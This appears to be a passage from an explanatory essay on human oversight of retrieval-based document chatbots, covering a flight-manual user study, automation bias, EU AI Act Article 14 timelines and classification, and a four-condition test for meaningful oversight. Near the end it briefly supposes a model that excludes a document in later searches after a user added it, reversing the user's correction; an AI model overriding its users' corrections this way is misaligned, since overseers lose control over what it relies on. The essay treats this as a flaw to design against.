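Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, tested whether people get better results with a larger model. They asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages and paid a bonus for correct answers. Each participant had a PDF of the manual and a chatbot that showed the passages it had used. The chatbot ran on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, and participants didn't know which.

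For every model size, participants did significantly better than the same chatbot when researchers gave it the original questions. Participants with the 8B model also did better than those with the 3B model, but the difference between 8B and 70B could have been due to chance (p = 0.354). People can rephrase a question, split it up or look in the manual, which may make up for some of a smaller model's weaknesses.

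The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from people reading the manual themselves. Participants reported using only the chatbot for 66% of the questions, both the chatbot and the manual for 25%, and only the manual for 7%. All three versions of the chatbot used the same search, so the experiment tested whether a larger model helps people get better answers from retrieved passages. It didn't test Glean's claim that a larger model chooses better documents. The models in the study are also far less capable than the best ones available in 2026.

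Participants did worst on a question about how long a plane takes to turn around at the standard rate. Turning around requires a 180-degree turn, but the chatbot often gave information about a full 360-degree circle. Participants had a financial reason to answer correctly, but they often missed the difference even when the text in front of them mentioned 360 degrees.

People's ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. They answered the fewest questions correctly with the 3B model, but their overall rating for it, 7.0, wasn't significantly different from the 70B model's 7.7. They rated the 8B model only 4.4, although they answered more questions correctly with it than with the 3B model. A company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction could easily choose the less accurate version.

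### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and requires human oversight of those it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that develop these systems, called providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Some measures may be built into the system, while others may be tasks for the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

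The people responsible for oversight must be able to do five things. The second column of the table lists what each could mean for a document chatbot, but the Act doesn't mention these features.

| What Article 14 requires people to be able to do | Possible feature in a document chatbot |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect faults | A description of what the search covers and which searches failed |
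| Stay aware of automation bias | A specific warning, such as "All three sources are plans" |
| Interpret the output correctly | The passages behind each sentence |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to reject the answer or correct the context |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A button that halts the search midway |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of this tendency, which is less demanding than preventing it. The participants in the flight manual study could have known about automation bias and still overlooked the difference between 180 and 360 degrees.

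In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how the Act divides this responsibility between providers and deployers. They conclude that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For instance, a provider can build a good evidence panel, but the deployer decides how much time an employee has to use it.

A user who can override an answer may not be able to control which documents the chatbot uses. For example, a manager can delete a bad summary even if the software offers no way to remove the retrieved plan and try again. Deleting the summary is enough for some tasks, but not when the user needs a correct answer and can't easily produce one without the chatbot.

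### Which document chatbots are high-risk

Most workplace document chatbots probably fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists eight areas in which certain uses are high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a chatbot for finding marketing documents isn't on the list, but one that helps an employer choose between job applicants would normally be high-risk.

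Providers can exempt a listed system if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work that a person has already completed, or meets another of the Act's conditions. They can't exempt a system that profiles people, and adding a human reviewer isn't enough to qualify a system for exemption.

The draft's examples from the courts are the most useful for retrieval, because they distinguish between finding documents and interpreting them.

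| Tool | Likely class under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Search of case law by keyword or area of law | Generally not high-risk |
| Search of case evidence that points to the relevant places | Not high-risk |
| Tool that selects precedents from the facts of a case for a judge | High-risk |
| Tool that draws legal conclusions from several sources for a judge | Likely high-risk |
| Tool for a lawyer who represents a party | Outside the rule for courts |
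| Chatbot that explains procedures on a court's website | Outside the rule for courts |

A tool that chooses precedents by analysing the facts has already made part of the legal judgment, because a judge may never consider a case that the tool leaves out. The draft also treats linked AI components, including those in agentic systems, as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into a harmless search tool and a separate tool that interprets the results.

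These classifications could still change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded describes the draft as non-binding and reports that the Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet either. The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

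Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although separate rules cover systems for public authorities. An older document chatbot could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 14.

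Since 2 August 2026, providers of ordinary chatbots have had a lighter duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for internal assistants used by properly trained employees. The manager probably already knows that the marketing chatbot is an AI system, and a notice saying so wouldn't reveal the missing report.

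### A test of meaningful oversight

For a person's oversight of retrieved documents to be meaningful, four conditions have to hold:

1. The person can see the relevant evidence, including important documents that the software found but left out.
2. The person has the knowledge and time to judge it.
3. The person can change what the model reads.
4. The change takes effect in the next answer and in any later searches.

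The person can correct the answer only if every condition is met. The manager can't object if she doesn't know that a report was left out. People in the flight manual study could read the passages but misjudged them. Someone who recognizes the wrong document but can't remove it can only reject the answer. If the removal doesn't persist, the correction fails even though the person did everything right.

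A rough calculation shows why one weak condition matters so much. Suppose the interface reveals the relevant evidence half the time, the user then judges it correctly 80% of the time, can always make the change, and the change works 90% of the time. The chance of a successful correction is

0.50 × 0.80 × 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.36

Making every change take effect would raise this to 40%, and always showing the relevant evidence would raise it to 72%. These percentages are invented, but a company could estimate its own by planting known errors and recording where users fail to correct them.

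The result depends on the person as well as the interface. The manager may recognize the launch report from its title, while a new employee looking at the same screen may not. Checking also takes time and effort, and people often don't open sources even when they can. A company that expects an employee to approve 200 answers a day can't assume that the employee has judged the evidence for each one.

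The table shows the test applied to a citation list, a source switch like the filter Glean removed, and a topic map that lets users choose documents.

| Condition | Citation list | Source switch | Topic map |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the evidence | Cited documents only | Names of sources, not documents | Much of the collection, including documents the search missed |
| Judge it | Possible if the user opens the documents | Requires knowing where documents are stored | Requires understanding the groups and their labels |
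| Change it | No | Whole sources only | Groups or single documents |
| Change takes effect | Nothing to apply | Yes, if every search obeys the switch | Yes, if the model has to use the selection |

With only a citation list, the manager can reject the summary but can't change the context. To get the launch report into the next answer, the manager would have to describe it in a new question without knowing that it exists.

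A source switch does better on the last two conditions. If the chatbot keeps using old emails, the manager can switch off email and be fairly confident that later searches will leave it out. But the switch doesn't show what else the emails contain, so the manager might lose the only message with the corrected launch date. The switch also can't separate last year's report from next year's plan if both come from SharePoint.

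A topic map comes closest to meeting all four conditions, since the manager can find the launch report on it and add the report to the context. The manager still needs enough time to explore the map and a label that gives them a reason to open the right group. With agentic retrieval, the map should also mark which documents the model has read, excluded or never found. The map fails the last condition if the model can exclude the report in a later search after the manager has added it. The software should keep the report in the context until the manager removes it or approves the model's request to leave it out.

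A company shouldn't count its users as a safeguard against bad retrieval if they can't see what the software left out, or if the model can reverse their corrections. An interface with either flaw can still save time or catch some errors.
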